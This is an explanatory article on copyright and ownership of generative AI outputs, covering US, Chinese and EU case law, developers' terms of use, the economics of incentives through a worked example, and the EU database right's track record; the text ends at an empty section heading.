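# Ownership of AI outputs and the incentives of AI developers and users

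## Who owns what an AI model produces?

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound, code or data, called AI outputs, in response to a prompt (a request or set of instructions). Since about 2022, courts and government offices have been working out how existing rules about who owns a novel, a photograph or a piece of software apply to these outputs. In most countries, nobody owns an output that a model made without much creative help from a person. The exceptions matter because a company that wants to publish or sell AI-made material needs to know which parts a competitor may lawfully copy.

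The right in question is nearly always copyright, the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute an original work for a fixed term. In the United States that term is the author's life plus 70 years, or, for work that employees produce on the job, 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends sooner. Copyright arises as soon as the author creates the work, but an American author must generally register it with the Copyright Office, a federal agency, before suing a copier. Most of the American law on AI outputs has developed from that agency's refusals to register them. Copyright covers expression but not ideas, so anyone may write about a shipwrecked sailor in their own sentences.

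Copyright that covers very little is called thin copyright. For example, a scholar who edits an anthology of poems from the 1700s owns her selection and ordering of them, but a rival may still reprint any poem in the book. A sui generis right is one that a legislature creates for a single kind of subject matter, outside copyright and patents. The best-known example is the European Union's database right, which rewards investment whether or not anyone was creative. Britain and Ukraine have special rules for computer-generated works.

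The developer that built and trained an AI model has some claim to own its output, and so does the user who wrote the prompt. The model itself is another candidate, and one American inventor spent seven years arguing for it. If none of these claims succeeds, nobody owns the output and anyone who obtains it may copy it. A single unedited output is the hardest to own. If a person edits it, the edits may carry a copyright. A person who selects and arranges a collection of outputs may hold a thin copyright in the collection, even if every item in it is free to copy. If an output reproduces an existing work closely enough to infringe, that work's author has a claim regardless of who owns the rest.

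### The machine as author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture he titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". In 2019 he applied to register the picture's copyright. He listed the machine as the only author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the work autonomously. The Copyright Office refused because no human being had created the picture, and refused twice more when he asked it to reconsider. Thaler sued and lost in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., in 2023, and again on appeal in March 2025.

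Circuit Judge Millett (2025) held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the Copyright Act of 1976 protects only work "authored in the first instance by a human being", a rule known as the human authorship requirement. Congress did not define "author", so the court inferred its meaning from the Act's other provisions. An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation, but a machine cannot own property. The length of the copyright depends on how long the author lives, and certain rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. A transfer needs the owner's signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. The Act describes machines as tools that have owners and need repair.

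Millett conceded that some of these points are weak on their own. An author need not have children, and married women's books had copyright in the nineteenth century even though the law stopped the women from owning it. But her argument rests on the Act as a whole, and the history supports it. In 1966 the head of the Copyright Office told Congress that the crucial question was whether the computer was merely an assisting instrument. The Office put a human-origin rule in its manual in 1973. The next year Congress created a commission to study computers and copyright, which concluded that a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, contributes no authorship to what people make with it. The commission's final report came out two years after the Act, but the court took it as good evidence of the common assumption in 1976.

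Thaler's fallback argument was that the machine was in effect his employee. American law lets an employer be "considered the author" of what its staff produce, and therefore own the copyright. The court answered that this rule gives a human author's rights to the employer, so it doesn't apply when there is no human author.

The court also considered incentives. Thaler warned that the human-authorship requirement would discourage the people who build and run creative machines. Millett replied that machines do not respond to economic incentives, and that people who make things with AI's help can still hold the copyright, since the rule requires only that the author be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", not the machine. That is reassuring only if operating or using an AI system often amounts to authorship, and the court did not decide when a developer or user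 qualifies as an author. Thaler had told the Office from the beginning that the picture came from the machine alone. He first argued in the district court that he was the author himself because he had built and instructed the machine, and by then he had waived the point.

The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on March 2, 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Solicitor General, representing the federal government, had asked it to refuse. According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), people on both sides of the authorship debate had wanted the Court to take the case and clarify the law. The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but sets no precedent, so another federal appeals court could still read the Act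 differently. That looks unlikely, since the Seventh Circuit held in 2011 that authors must be human and the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2018 that an animal cannot be an author.

### How much a user must contribute

The remaining American dispute is about whether users can hold copyright in what they make with AI. The fullest official treatment is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). The Office had received more than 10,000 public comments, about half of them on whether AI outputs can be copyrighted. Nearly all commenters agreed that material generated wholly by AI cannot be, but they disagreed about material with some human contribution.

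The Office holds that, given the technology generally available, a prompt alone never makes the user an author. Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) quotes the Office as writing that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas". A prompt may be original enough to have copyright as a short piece of writing, but that gives its writer no claim to the model's output.

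The reasoning comes from disputes over commissioned works that predate generative AI. A charity, the Community for Creative Non-Violence, commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions. The Supreme Court held that the artist was an author because he had turned the idea into a physical work, and the appeals court said that ordering the work and offering directions would not make the charity a co-author. In another case, a man had a printer rescale and print a collection of maps to his exact specification. The man was the author because the printer's work was mechanical. The cases differ in how many expressive choices the sculptor and the printer made, and the Office likewise considers how many the AI model made.

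Universal Music Group told the Copyright Office that the user of a music generator is like someone who asks a musician friend for a pretty love song in a major key and then claims to have co-written it. The Intellectual Property Owners Association took the other side, arguing that a user who asks the image generator Midjourney for a cityscape under water will get one. That is true, but a cityscape under water is an idea, and the copyright question is about everything else in the picture.

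The Office illustrated that point with an image that an AI system had produced from a prompt about a cat in a robe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* (2025) notes that the prompt left the model to determine the cat's breed, coloring, size, pose and expression. The model also put clothes under the robe and added a human hand that did not belong there. The Office was also unpersuaded by users who revise a prompt repeatedly. In its view, this is like rolling the dice again, which gives them more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them.

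The cat picture is good evidence about the prompt that produced it but weaker evidence about prompting in general. Photographs also contain many things the photographer did not plan. Three copyright professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a person who instructs a model in enough detail should qualify as the author of the result. The Office limited its conclusion to current technology, so the line could move in either direction. A model that follows a two-page specification exactly is close to the map printer. A user who gives an AI agent one sentence and lets it work alone for hours, choosing the structure, wording and fixes, has a weaker claim than the person who prompted the cat picture.

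Users who do more than prompt can own something. A user who feeds in her own drawing keeps copyright in whatever viewers can still see of it in the output. She also owns any creative reworking of an output and any creative selection and arrangement of outputs, though copyright in selection and arrangement is thin. The Office had already divided a work along these lines in 2023, when it refused to protect the AI-made images in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but protected the author's text and her arrangement of words and pictures. Using AI as an assistant does not weaken a copyright claim, so film studios that use it to make an actor look younger, or writers who use it to sketch an outline, keep their rights in the finished work.

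The U.S. Copyright Office found no case for new legislation to extend copyright to AI-generated material or to create a sui generis right for it. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the Office's director, Shira Perlmutter, said that protecting material whose expression a machine determined would "undermine rather than further the constitutional goals of copyright". The Office's opinion does not have the force of law. A 2024 Supreme Court decision, which the appeals court cited in Thaler's case, requires judges to use their own judgment about what a statute means, so they need not defer to the Office's reading of "author".

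### Allen v. Perlmutter

This question has come before a judge in Colorado. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He said he used at least 624 prompts, and he then retouched the image in Photoshop. The Copyright Office refused to register it after he declined to disclaim the parts that Midjourney had generated, and he sued in September 2024. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* notes that he later hired the lawyer who represents Thaler. Unlike Thaler, who insisted that no human had made his picture, Allen insists that a human made his.

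Allen's best argument is a comparison with photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court rejected the objection that the camera had done the work and gave copyright to a portrait photographer because he had posed the sitter, picked the costume and arranged the scene. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* describes Allen's claim that the Copyright Office applies a double standard, since photographers get copyright even when chance shapes the picture, while people who use AI must show precise control. The Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, filed on January 16, 2026, argues that Allen gave Midjourney ideas, that Midjourney made the expressive choices, and that he revised the result only modestly. He could have registered his Photoshop work alone if he had been willing to disclaim the rest.

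Both sides have a point about the 1884 case. The photographer chose the pose and drapery before he took the picture, whereas Allen chose among finished images. But photographers also choose among finished images when they use a contact sheet, and no one asks them to disclaim the parts of a picture they didn't arrange, such as clouds.

Both parties have asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. It was still pending when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) appeared on May 28, and at the end of August the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* listed the filings but no ruling. A win for Allen would help people who refine an image over hundreds of attempts. It would do much less for people who type one line and publish the result, which is how many outputs are made.

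### China

In China, the Beijing Internet Court found for the user on very similar facts in *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023. Li had used the open image model Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman and had posted it online. Liu, a blogger, cut off the watermark and used the picture without permission to illustrate a poem. The court ruled that the picture was a copyrightable work and that Li was its author. He had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the technical parameters, and adjusted both after seeing the first results until he was satisfied, and the judges found that this process reflected his own aesthetic choices. They ordered Liu to apologize and pay 500 yuan, roughly 70 dollars.

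The judges also ruled out the other claimants. The model could not be an author because it is not a person. Its designers had made a tool but neither intended to create this picture nor took part in creating it, and their license gave up any claim to outputs. The court also gave a reason that Thaler would have welcomed: recognizing the user's rights would encourage people to create with the newest tools. No evidence supported that prediction, but the court did not need any to decide the case.

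A court in Changshu, in Jiangsu province, followed the same approach in a ruling that became public in March 2025, and its judgment shows more clearly how far such a right reaches. The claimant, Lin, had used Midjourney and then Photoshop to make an image of a huge half-heart balloon resting on water. Two companies were involved in posting the image and in putting up a real inflatable half-heart. The court found that Lin had copyright in the image and awarded 10,000 yuan over the posting. It found that the inflatable did not infringe, because it shared with the image only the idea of half a heart on the water, and copyright does not protect ideas. So even where users win, a competitor can build or generate another version of the same concept.

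In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court announced a decision that puts the burden of proof on users who claim copyright in AI-generated images. They have to explain their creative thinking, show their prompts and show how they selected and changed the results. The claimant had kept no original records and offered a reconstruction made afterwards. The court did not accept it as proof and rejected the claim. Chinese and American law are therefore closer than they seemed after *Li v. Liu*. Chinese courts count choosing prompts and adjusting settings as creative work, which the US Copyright Office does not, but they now expect evidence of that work. A Chinese user who wants to own an image has reason to save every prompt, setting and draft, though people who generate thousands of images will seldom have done so.

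### The European Union

European Union law has no provision specifically on AI outputs. The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, has held generally since 2009 that copyright protects a work if it is the "author's own intellectual creation". In a 2011 case about a portrait photograph, it explained that the author must have put a personal touch on the work by making free and creative choices. The photographer could do this by choosing the background, pose, lighting, framing, angle or developing technique.

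Under this test, much as in the United States, copyright in an AI output depends on whether a person made the choices that give the output its form. A short prompt leaves nearly all of those choices to the model. The test does not rule out copyright in work made through a long and careful process, and national courts have room to differ. In an early case, in 2023, the Municipal Court in Prague ruled against a man who had asked the image generator DALL-E for a picture of two people signing a contract. A law firm had copied the picture from his website. He lost because his only evidence that he had created it was his own word, and the court doubted that a prompt was more than an idea.

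### What developers' terms hand over

Most users read, at most, the developer's terms of use, which say that they own their outputs. OpenAI's terms, as they stood in 2025, provided that, as between the company and the user, the user owns the output, and that OpenAI assigns to the user all its rights in it, "if any". Anthropic used nearly the same wording, including "if any". Google promised not to claim ownership of original content that its services generate. Midjourney told users that they own what they create as far as the law allows.

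The words "if any" matter because a company cannot assign a right it does not have. When a model writes an essay from an American user's one line of instructions, the user has contributed only an idea. The developer wrote the software and trained the model, but it never saw the instructions and chose none of the sentences, so on the Copyright Office's reasoning it is even further from authorship than the user. No copyright ever existed, so the developer had nothing to assign and the user receives nothing. In China, a user who has worked hard enough on an image is its author from the start, so the assignment again adds nothing, because the right never belonged to the developer.

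The clause still protects the user against the developer, which would find it very hard to sue its own customer for republishing an output after promising that the customer owns it. This protection also matters if a court or a special statute treats the developer as the owner. Under the British rule, for instance, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the necessary arrangements for creating it, and a developer might conceivably fit that description. But the clause does not bind outsiders, so the user cannot rely on it to stop a stranger who copies the essay from the user's website.

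OpenAI also warned its users that other people may get similar outputs from the same model, and that its assignment of rights does not extend to those outputs. Two users with nearly identical product descriptions would each "own" their text, and neither could stop the other from using theirs.

Developers keep some control because the contracts that give customers ownership of outputs also restrict how customers may use them. The most important restriction is a ban on using outputs to train competing models. These restrictions are contractual, so they don't depend on copyright.

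## Do AI outputs need a property right in order to be made?

People may have good reason to make an AI output even if they can't stop others from copying it. Cooks, for example, invent dishes that any rival may serve. Copyright is based on the belief that some other works, such as films, would not be made if anyone could copy them. Whether an AI output needs a property right in order to be made depends mostly on how much it costs to make and how quickly others can copy it.

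### The standard case for copyright

Ten economists worked through the reasoning in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (2025), a volume for the U.S. Copyright Office edited by its chief economist, Brent Lutes. Lutes begins with two features of creative works. They are non-rival, meaning that one person's enjoyment of a film, for example, leaves no less of it for anyone else. They are also non-excludable, meaning that once a work is in circulation, its maker has trouble keeping people who haven't paid from using it.

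The first copy of a creative work is expensive and later copies are cheap. In *The dubious utilitarian argument for granting copyright in AI-generated works* (2025), the legal scholar Patrick Goold gives the example of the film *Wicked*, which had a budget of $145 million. A copyist spends none of that, so he can undercut the studio and still make a profit. A second copyist can undercut the first, and online the price ends up near zero. A studio that foresees this will not make the film, even if audiences would have paid far more in total than it cost.

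Copyright temporarily stops others from copying a work, so its owner can charge enough to recover the cost of creating it. But that price also excludes people who would have paid less, even though serving them would have cost nothing. Economists call this deadweight loss. Later creators also lose, because they have to pay for access to the works they build on. *Market Design for AI* (2026) places this trade-off between incentives and access at the core of American intellectual property law. An owner should therefore get only enough exclusivity to recover the cost, since any more reduces access without producing new work.

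### A worked example

Suppose a publisher is thinking of making a digital guide to the mushrooms of one region. Each month for a year, 1,000 new people want it. Half of them would pay up to $10 and the other half up to $4, and anyone who can't get the guide that month loses interest. Extra copies cost nothing to make. The publisher earns the most by charging $10, because 500 buyers at $10 bring in $5,000 a month, while 1,000 buyers at $4 bring in $4,000.

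Without copyright, a copyist puts the same guide online after three months, the price falls to zero, and the publisher's income stops at $15,000. With copyright, the publisher earns $60,000 over the year. But the guide is worth $7,000 a month to readers if all of them get it and only $5,000 if the $4 readers go without, so each month of exclusivity loses $2,000 of that value. The table shows the net benefit, which is the guide's value to everyone who reads it minus the cost of making it.

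| Cost of the first copy | Net benefit without copyright | Net benefit with copyright |
|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | $0 (not made) | $0 (not made) |
| $40,000 | $0 (not made) | $20,000 |
| $10,000 | $68,000 | $50,000 |
| $200 | $77,800 | $59,800 |

Copyright helps only if the first copy costs between $15,000 and $60,000. Below $15,000, the three-month head start covers the cost of the guide, and copyright only keeps it from the $4 readers for the other nine months, a loss of $18,000. Even the $40,000 guide needs only eight months of exclusivity to break even, and limiting exclusivity to that period would raise the net benefit to $28,000. An American publisher whose employees wrote the guide would get at least 95 years of copyright.

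A guide that costs $200 to make earns that back in a little over a day. The argument that AI outputs need no property right rests mainly on this quick return, but the return also depends on how long copyists take to republish the guide. If software finds and republishes it after a week, the head start is worth about $1,200, and a $10,000 guide that was worth making when copying took longer no longer is. AI may well shorten the delay as it lowers the cost, so falling costs remove the need for a property right only if they fall faster than the value of the head start.

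### The argument from cheap production

In a chapter of Lutes's volume, the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel apply this reasoning to AI. If the fixed cost of AI works is low enough, they write, people will make as many as society needs without copyright, and granting it would only restrict access. They say this would hold even if AI works were worth more than the human work they displace. They do not say that the cost is low enough, and they call the question largely unstudied. There is also little theoretical work, according to *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026), though Yang and Zhang have modeled how copyright in outputs interacts with the rules on training data.

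Goold is more confident that the condition holds. He has never painted anything, yet he has produced hundreds of images with Midjourney, and distributing them online costs practically nothing. He accepts that copyright would encourage some people in some situations, but doubts that it would lead to many more works overall. His conclusion is a bet, because he says he doesn't know whether the benefits of protection would exceed the costs.

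Cheap production also makes copyright less valuable to its owner. Copyright stops people from copying the mushroom guide, but it doesn't stop them from asking a model for another guide to the same mushrooms. If anyone can produce a comparable guide for $200, the publisher can't keep charging $10, even with copyright. With 12,000 interested readers a year, a price of two cents would cover the $200.

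Digital music is a partial precedent. Illegal copying roughly halved revenue from recorded music, which under the standard theory should have reduced the supply of new songs. The supply did not fall, and Reimers and Waldfogel think this was probably because recording, distribution and promotion became much cheaper at the same time. Bringing an album to market once cost about a million dollars, but musicians could now start one on a phone. Musicians still had copyrights, though piracy made them harder to enforce, so we can't infer from this what happens without any property right.

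The other common argument for a property right in outputs is that it would encourage companies to build better models. Goold replies that the law does not give Microsoft the copyright in documents written in Word to encourage word processing. Developers can patent what they invent, and he thinks a second exclusive right with the same goal would add costs and interact unpredictably with patents. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the U.S. Copyright Office that the hope of copyright in outputs drives hardly any innovation in generative AI.

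International comparison weakly supports the same conclusion. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the United States and China invest much more in AI than Britain does. Neither country has a specific copyright rule for AI-generated works, whereas Britain has had one for computer-generated works since 1988, as *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* observes. Many other things drive investment in AI, so this comparison shows only that developers can invest without such a rule.

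### Costs that AI does not remove

In *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024) call it extremely unlikely that a blanket ban on protecting AI outputs would benefit society. This is compatible with Waldfogel's other position, though the two seem opposed. An output needs no property right if the cost of making it is low enough, and a blanket ban makes sense only if that is true in nearly every case.

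The paper separates the cost of creating something from the cost of developing it into a product. People write novels and tinker in garages with no prospect of a copyright or patent, but a company that films a script or tests a drug must spend much more. In an earlier draft, de Rassenfosse and colleagues wrote that AI had so far lowered the cost of creation much more than the cost of development, so protection might still matter for development. The published June version omits that sentence.

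This argument is weaker for films than it looks. A studio that spends $100 million filming an AI-written script owns the copyright in the film, because people directed, acted and edited it. A rival may use the unowned script but has to pay for its own production. Copying remains a threat only to development spending that adds no human expression to the product.

Checking is the clearest case. Suppose a model drafts 300 entries for the mushroom guide for $200, and the publisher pays an expert $20,000 to verify them, since a mistake about a poisonous species could kill a reader. The first copy costs $20,200, more than the head start brings in, so without protection the publisher drops the project.

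*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (Elmahjub, 2025) considers the objection that people will not bother to refine AI outputs without copyright. Elmahjub replies that the law can protect the human contribution and leave the raw output free for anyone to use, as American law already does. If the expert rewrites 100 entries, the publisher owns the new wording, and a copyist has to leave out the best third of the guide.

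But suppose she finds that 290 entries are correct and fixes the other ten. Most of the $20,000 paid for confirming text that she did not change, and copyright does not cover that text. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that copyright rewards creativity, not effort. The choice and ordering of entries might earn a thin copyright, but a complete list in alphabetical order involves hardly any choice. Elmahjub also argues that market demand already gives people a reason to polish their work, but this is true only while they can charge for it, which copying prevents.

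Finding out which works will sell can cost as much as checking them. Nobody can reliably predict which songs or books will succeed, so the successes have to pay for the failures. If a publisher generates 100 guides at $200 each and only the mushroom guide sells, that guide has to earn back $20,000. A copyist can wait to see which guide sells and copy only that one. *Patents after the Invention Machine* (de Rassenfosse, 2026) describes a similar change in patents, where AI makes "candidate inventions" cheap to generate. Somebody still has to find out which candidates are any good.

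Long runs by AI agents, which are models that work through many steps by themselves, could bring back the original problem of an expensive first copy and free copies afterwards. An agent may use a great deal of computing power on one task. If a company spends $30,000 on computing to have an agent write a software library, the economics resemble those of a human-written library, and the economic case for a property right is strongest. But if the company's only instruction was a paragraph long, American law gives it little or nothing to own, so its legal claim is among the weakest.

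Some expensive runs don't fit this description. If an agent spends $30,000 finding the cause of a fault in a chemical plant, the valuable part is a fact, and copyright would not protect it even if a person had found it.

### Denying copyright can change how people work

In a Brookings Institution commentary, *Copyright alone cannot protect the future of creative work*, Mark MacCarthy (2025) argues for protecting works that people make with AI. He writes that if anyone may copy AI-made songs, scripts and news reports, companies will lose much of their incentive to use AI and fewer such works will appear. He expects companies to settle for thin copyright in the selection and arrangement of material, which he considers a weak and uncertain defense against mass copying.

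The same commentary predicts that AI will let companies make high-quality content at a fraction of today's cost, which is the usual reason for thinking they need less protection. His argument works better as a claim about how companies choose between human and AI labor. Suppose the publisher can pay people $40,000 to write the mushroom guide, with copyright, or have a model write it for $200, without copyright. The human version earns a profit of $20,000. The AI version earns $14,800 before the copyist arrives, so the publisher hires the writers. Society gets a guide with a net benefit of $20,000 instead of $77,800. Copyright in the AI version would reverse the publisher's choice, and so would a head start of slightly more than four months.

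De Rassenfosse and colleagues similarly argue that if nobody can protect what a machine makes, companies will limit their use of machines so that they can claim a right. The loss is greatest when only one company can make the work. Any newcomer could publish a $200 mushroom guide and take the readers, so the human-written version would stop earning its $20,000. A studio making a sequel has no such competitor, because nobody else may lawfully use its characters. But its copyright in those characters would probably also let it sue anyone who copied an AI-made sequel, so it has less to fear from using AI.

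MacCarthy accepts that denying protection might preserve creative jobs for a while, but he doesn't think copyright exists to do that. People who value human authorship for its own sake would count the $40,000 paid to writers as a gain. The U.S. Copyright Office cited the harm to human authors as one reason for opposing new rights.

### Earning money without a right

Many AI outputs would be made even if anyone could copy them. A person who asks a model for a wedding speech wants to give the speech, and a shoe company that generates an advertisement gains nothing by stopping a rival from advertising the same shoes. In both cases, whoever pays for the output benefits from using it and doesn't need to sell copies to recover the cost.

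People who do want to sell copies can capture some of the value without a property right. Economists call this ability appropriability. The simplest way is to sell quickly. A summary of a morning's court ruling earns most of its revenue by that evening, so a slow copyist takes little. Secrecy works for products that customers can use without having a copy. For example, a company that keeps an AI-written pricing program on its own servers can sell the prices without showing anyone the code.

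Hosting works in a similar way. If the mushroom guide becomes a service that identifies photographs and adds new sightings each week, someone who copies today's text will have an outdated guide by next month. Copying can also be expensive. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite a 1981 survey in which imitating an existing invention cost about two-thirds as much as developing it. That gives inventors some natural protection, but copying a page of text costs almost nothing.

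A brand helps most when buyers can't judge quality. Anyone can copy the 290 unchanged entries for free, but a reader deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat has good reason to want the edition the expert put her name to, and trademark law stops the copyist from using the publisher's name. Art buyers also pay for the source. *AI and the visual arts* (Wang and Turner Lee, 2025) reports that "Machine Hallucinations", an AI-generated work, sold for more than $270,000 at Christie's, even though AI-generated art has no copyright. But an auction sells a particular object by a known artist, and few AI outputs are tied to a particular object or a known artist.

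Bundling means selling many works together for one price. Apple Music and Spotify helped the music industry recover revenue after piracy, partly because subscribers preferred one large catalog to separate purchases. But the songs in those catalogs are copyrighted, so a rival service can't simply copy them. A bundle of unowned AI songs would have to rely on convenience and good recommendations.

These substitutes can restrict access too. A copyright owner can publish a work openly and still charge for copies, but a work kept secret gives later creators nothing to build on. A publisher that responds to copyists by putting the mushroom guide behind a $10 subscription shuts out readers who would pay only $4, just as copyright would, and the paywall, unlike copyright, never has to expire.

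## What did the European Union's database right achieve?

Nobody has tested what a property right in AI outputs would do, but the European Union has tried something similar. In 1996 it created a right to reward investment in databases, many of which had no copyright because compiling them took money and effort but little creativity. The United States debated such a right for years and never enacted it. European lawmakers hoped that the right would help their industry catch up with the American one, but it did not. The evidence is too poor to rule out any effect, but it makes a large effect less likely.

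### Why Europe created the right

European countries used to protect databases in different ways. Britain and Ireland gave copyright to a compilation if enough labor had gone into it, a standard called "sweat of the brow". Most continental countries required an intellectual creation, which ruled out most phone books and price lists. According to Sganga's *Sui Generis Protection of Non-creative Databases*, Britain supplied half of Europe's online database services in 1990. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, took this as a sign that strong protection brings investment.

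It was an ambiguous sign, because Britain also had the English language and a large financial center that bought a lot of data. And the United States had a much bigger database industry, even though protection there was getting weaker. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a phone book, that effort alone did not earn copyright, which left many American compilers of plain facts without copyright protection. The American lead still worried the European Commission. When it proposed the new right in 1992, the American market accounted for 56% of commercial CD-ROM titles and the European market for 15%, according to the Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018).

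The Commission wanted one rule for every member state. Extending copyright to every list that took labor to compile would have conflicted with the law in continental Europe, while requiring creativity would have ended protection for many British databases. The Database Directive, which the EU adopted in 1996, therefore protects databases in two ways. Copyright covers databases whose selection or arrangement is creative, the database right covers those that took substantial investment, and some databases get both.

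The second tier became stronger as the draft went through the EU's institutions. As Sganga recounts, the Commission's first version would have stopped only "unfair" extraction of data, and it included compulsory licenses, which oblige an owner to sell access. The European Parliament replaced "unfair" with "unauthorized", and the Council, where national governments sit, then removed the compulsory licenses. These changes turned something close to a rule against unfair competition into a full property right that its owner can sell.

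The European Union also tried to get other countries to adopt the database right. Foreign database makers could benefit only if their own country offered comparable protection, which alarmed American publishers. Within months, a congressman introduced a bill modeled on the Directive, with a term of 25 years (Cardinale, 2007, *Sui Generis Database Protection*). The House of Representatives passed a later version twice in 1998, and the House Judiciary Committee approved further bills in 1999 and 2004. None of these bills became law, partly because scientists and educators feared that researchers would have to pay for facts. A proposed international treaty also failed.

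### What the right covers

A database maker qualifies for the right by making a substantial investment, in money or skilled work, in the "obtaining, verification or presentation" of the contents. The maker can then stop others from copying a substantial part of those contents ("extraction") or making it available to the public ("re-utilization"). The right requires no registration and lasts 15 years, but a substantial new investment in the contents starts a new term, so a publisher who keeps updating a database may never lose protection.

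Unlike thin copyright, the database right protects the contents themselves, so a rival who copies them in a different order still infringes. It also protects investment in verification, such as the expert's costly checking of the mushroom guide, which had been unprotected. Whether entries written by an AI model can qualify is a separate problem.

The database right requires a substantial investment, but the bar is low. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted €4,000, and a court in Rome accepted the work of entering 4,000 records and then revising and standardizing them.

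The right does not stop anyone from gathering the same facts independently. A lawful user may take insubstantial parts of a published database, even if a contract forbids it, as long as this does not unreasonably harm the maker. National courts have drawn the line between substantial and insubstantial anywhere from 20% to 50% of a database, which makes the rule hard to follow. The exceptions are narrower than those in copyright. For example, countries may allow private copying only from non-electronic databases, and the exception for teaching and research does not let a researcher publish what she extracts.

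### Creating data and obtaining it

The EU's Court of Justice set the most important limit on the right. The British Horseracing Board, which then governed British horse racing, kept a database of horses, owners, jockeys and races that cost about £4 million a year to run. The Board sued the bookmaker William Hill for putting lists of races and runners on its betting website without permission. In November 2004, in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill*, the Court held that investment in "obtaining" contents covers the cost of finding and collecting existing material, but not the cost of creating it. The Board decided which horses would run in each race, so it had created those lists, and the checks it made while drawing them up did not count either. The Court took the same view that day in three cases about lists of football matches.

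This makes sense as a rule about incentives. A racing authority has to decide which horses are running in order to hold a race, so it would produce the list even if any bookmaker could copy it. The Commission calls such products spin-off databases. A spin-off database is also usually the only source of its data. If a publisher collects used-car prices from hundreds of dealers, a rival can ask the same dealers. But no rival can find out independently which horses the Board has entered, so a property right in the list would have been close to a monopoly on the information.

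In practice, it can be hard to tell whether data was created or obtained. An English court has held that a football league obtains data rather than creates it when it pays people to record goals, passes and fouls during a match. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a motorway company's records of the vehicles passing through its toll system. By the same logic, a company that fits sensors to its machines might own the readings. The distinction is even harder to draw when someone generates data with an AI model.

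After 2004, the right mostly protected publishers and other companies that collect material from outside sources. These companies are also the most likely to appear in the only usable set of statistics, which makes the right's effect easier to measure.

### Counting databases

In a 2001 study for the Canadian government, Stephen Maurer used the Gale Directory of Databases, a commercial catalog of databases and the companies that sell them, to follow 1,164 database providers in Canada, the United States, Britain, Germany and France from 1993 to 2001. He also interviewed lawyers, officials, academics and executives who knew the EU's Database Directive. *Database Protection and Academic Research* (Onsrud, 2001) summarizes the study. In the European countries, Maurer found a one-time boost in the number of databases and new companies, but growth returned to its previous rate after 1999. He advised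 Canada to wait and see. Maurer, the Dutch legal scholar Bernt Hugenholtz and Onsrud described the results later that year in "Europe's Database Experiment", published in *Science*.

A successful right might well produce a one-time boost. Publishers would make some databases that were not worth making without the right, and growth would then continue at its old rate from a higher level. The right would have achieved something if that higher level had lasted.

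The Commission used the same directory in its first evaluation of the right, in 2005. Copyright Evidence's *Commission of the European Communities (2005a)* reports that the directory's EU entries rose from 3,092 in 1998, the deadline for member states to put the Directive into national law, to 4,085 in 2001, then fell to 3,095 in 2004. The Commission concluded that the right had "no proven impact" on the production of databases and doubted that a thriving industry needed it.

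The comparison with the United States looked worse for Europe. Between 2002 and 2004, the European share of entries in the directory fell from 33% to 24%, while the American share rose from 62% to 72%. For the second evaluation, in 2018, the Commission's contractor found 4,684 European entries and 14,604 American ones in 2013. That was 3.1 American databases for every European one, compared with three in 2004. The gap that the right was supposed to close had barely changed since 2004, but it was wider than in 2002.

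These figures are weak evidence because the directory counts entries, while lawmakers wanted more investment. A short list of suppliers counts as one entry, the same as an archive of every court judgment in Germany, and if a publisher merges two databases, the total falls even though no content is lost. The Commission asked both its contractor and the industry for better statistics, but neither had any. Gale, an American publisher, may also have noticed American databases more readily than Greek or Portuguese ones, although a constant bias would distort the size of the gap more than its change over time.

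A bigger difficulty is that the rise from 1998 to 2001 coincided with the dot-com boom, and the fall with the slump that followed. The European count alone therefore cannot show that the right caused either. The shares are more informative because American companies went through the same slump, so the slump can explain Europe's loss of share only if it hit European databases much harder. The Court's narrowing of the right cannot explain the loss, because the ruling came in November 2004, when the fall had already happened.

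The number of European entries rose sharply between 2004 and 2008, just after the Court had narrowed the right. The Commission attributes the rise to publishers moving older databases online. The rise does not show that a weaker right was better for production, because ordinary publishers kept their protection after the Court's decision. But there is no sign that narrowing the right harmed production.

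The United States is also an imperfect control group, because it had a larger home market, a single main language and a head start in online services. Without the right, Europe's share might have fallen further. A comparison within Europe would be a better test. The Directive changed least in Britain, where labor alone had already earned copyright, and it gave French and Dutch compilers protection that many of them had lacked. If the right had been a strong incentive, database production should have grown faster in France and the Netherlands than in Britain after 1998. Other differences between the three countries could still affect that comparison.

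So the counts cannot prove that the right failed. But the European Commission accepts in its evaluation that the right is economically justified only if it leads to more databases. After two evaluations, the best available statistics show no lasting increase that anyone can attribute to the right.

### What the owners reported

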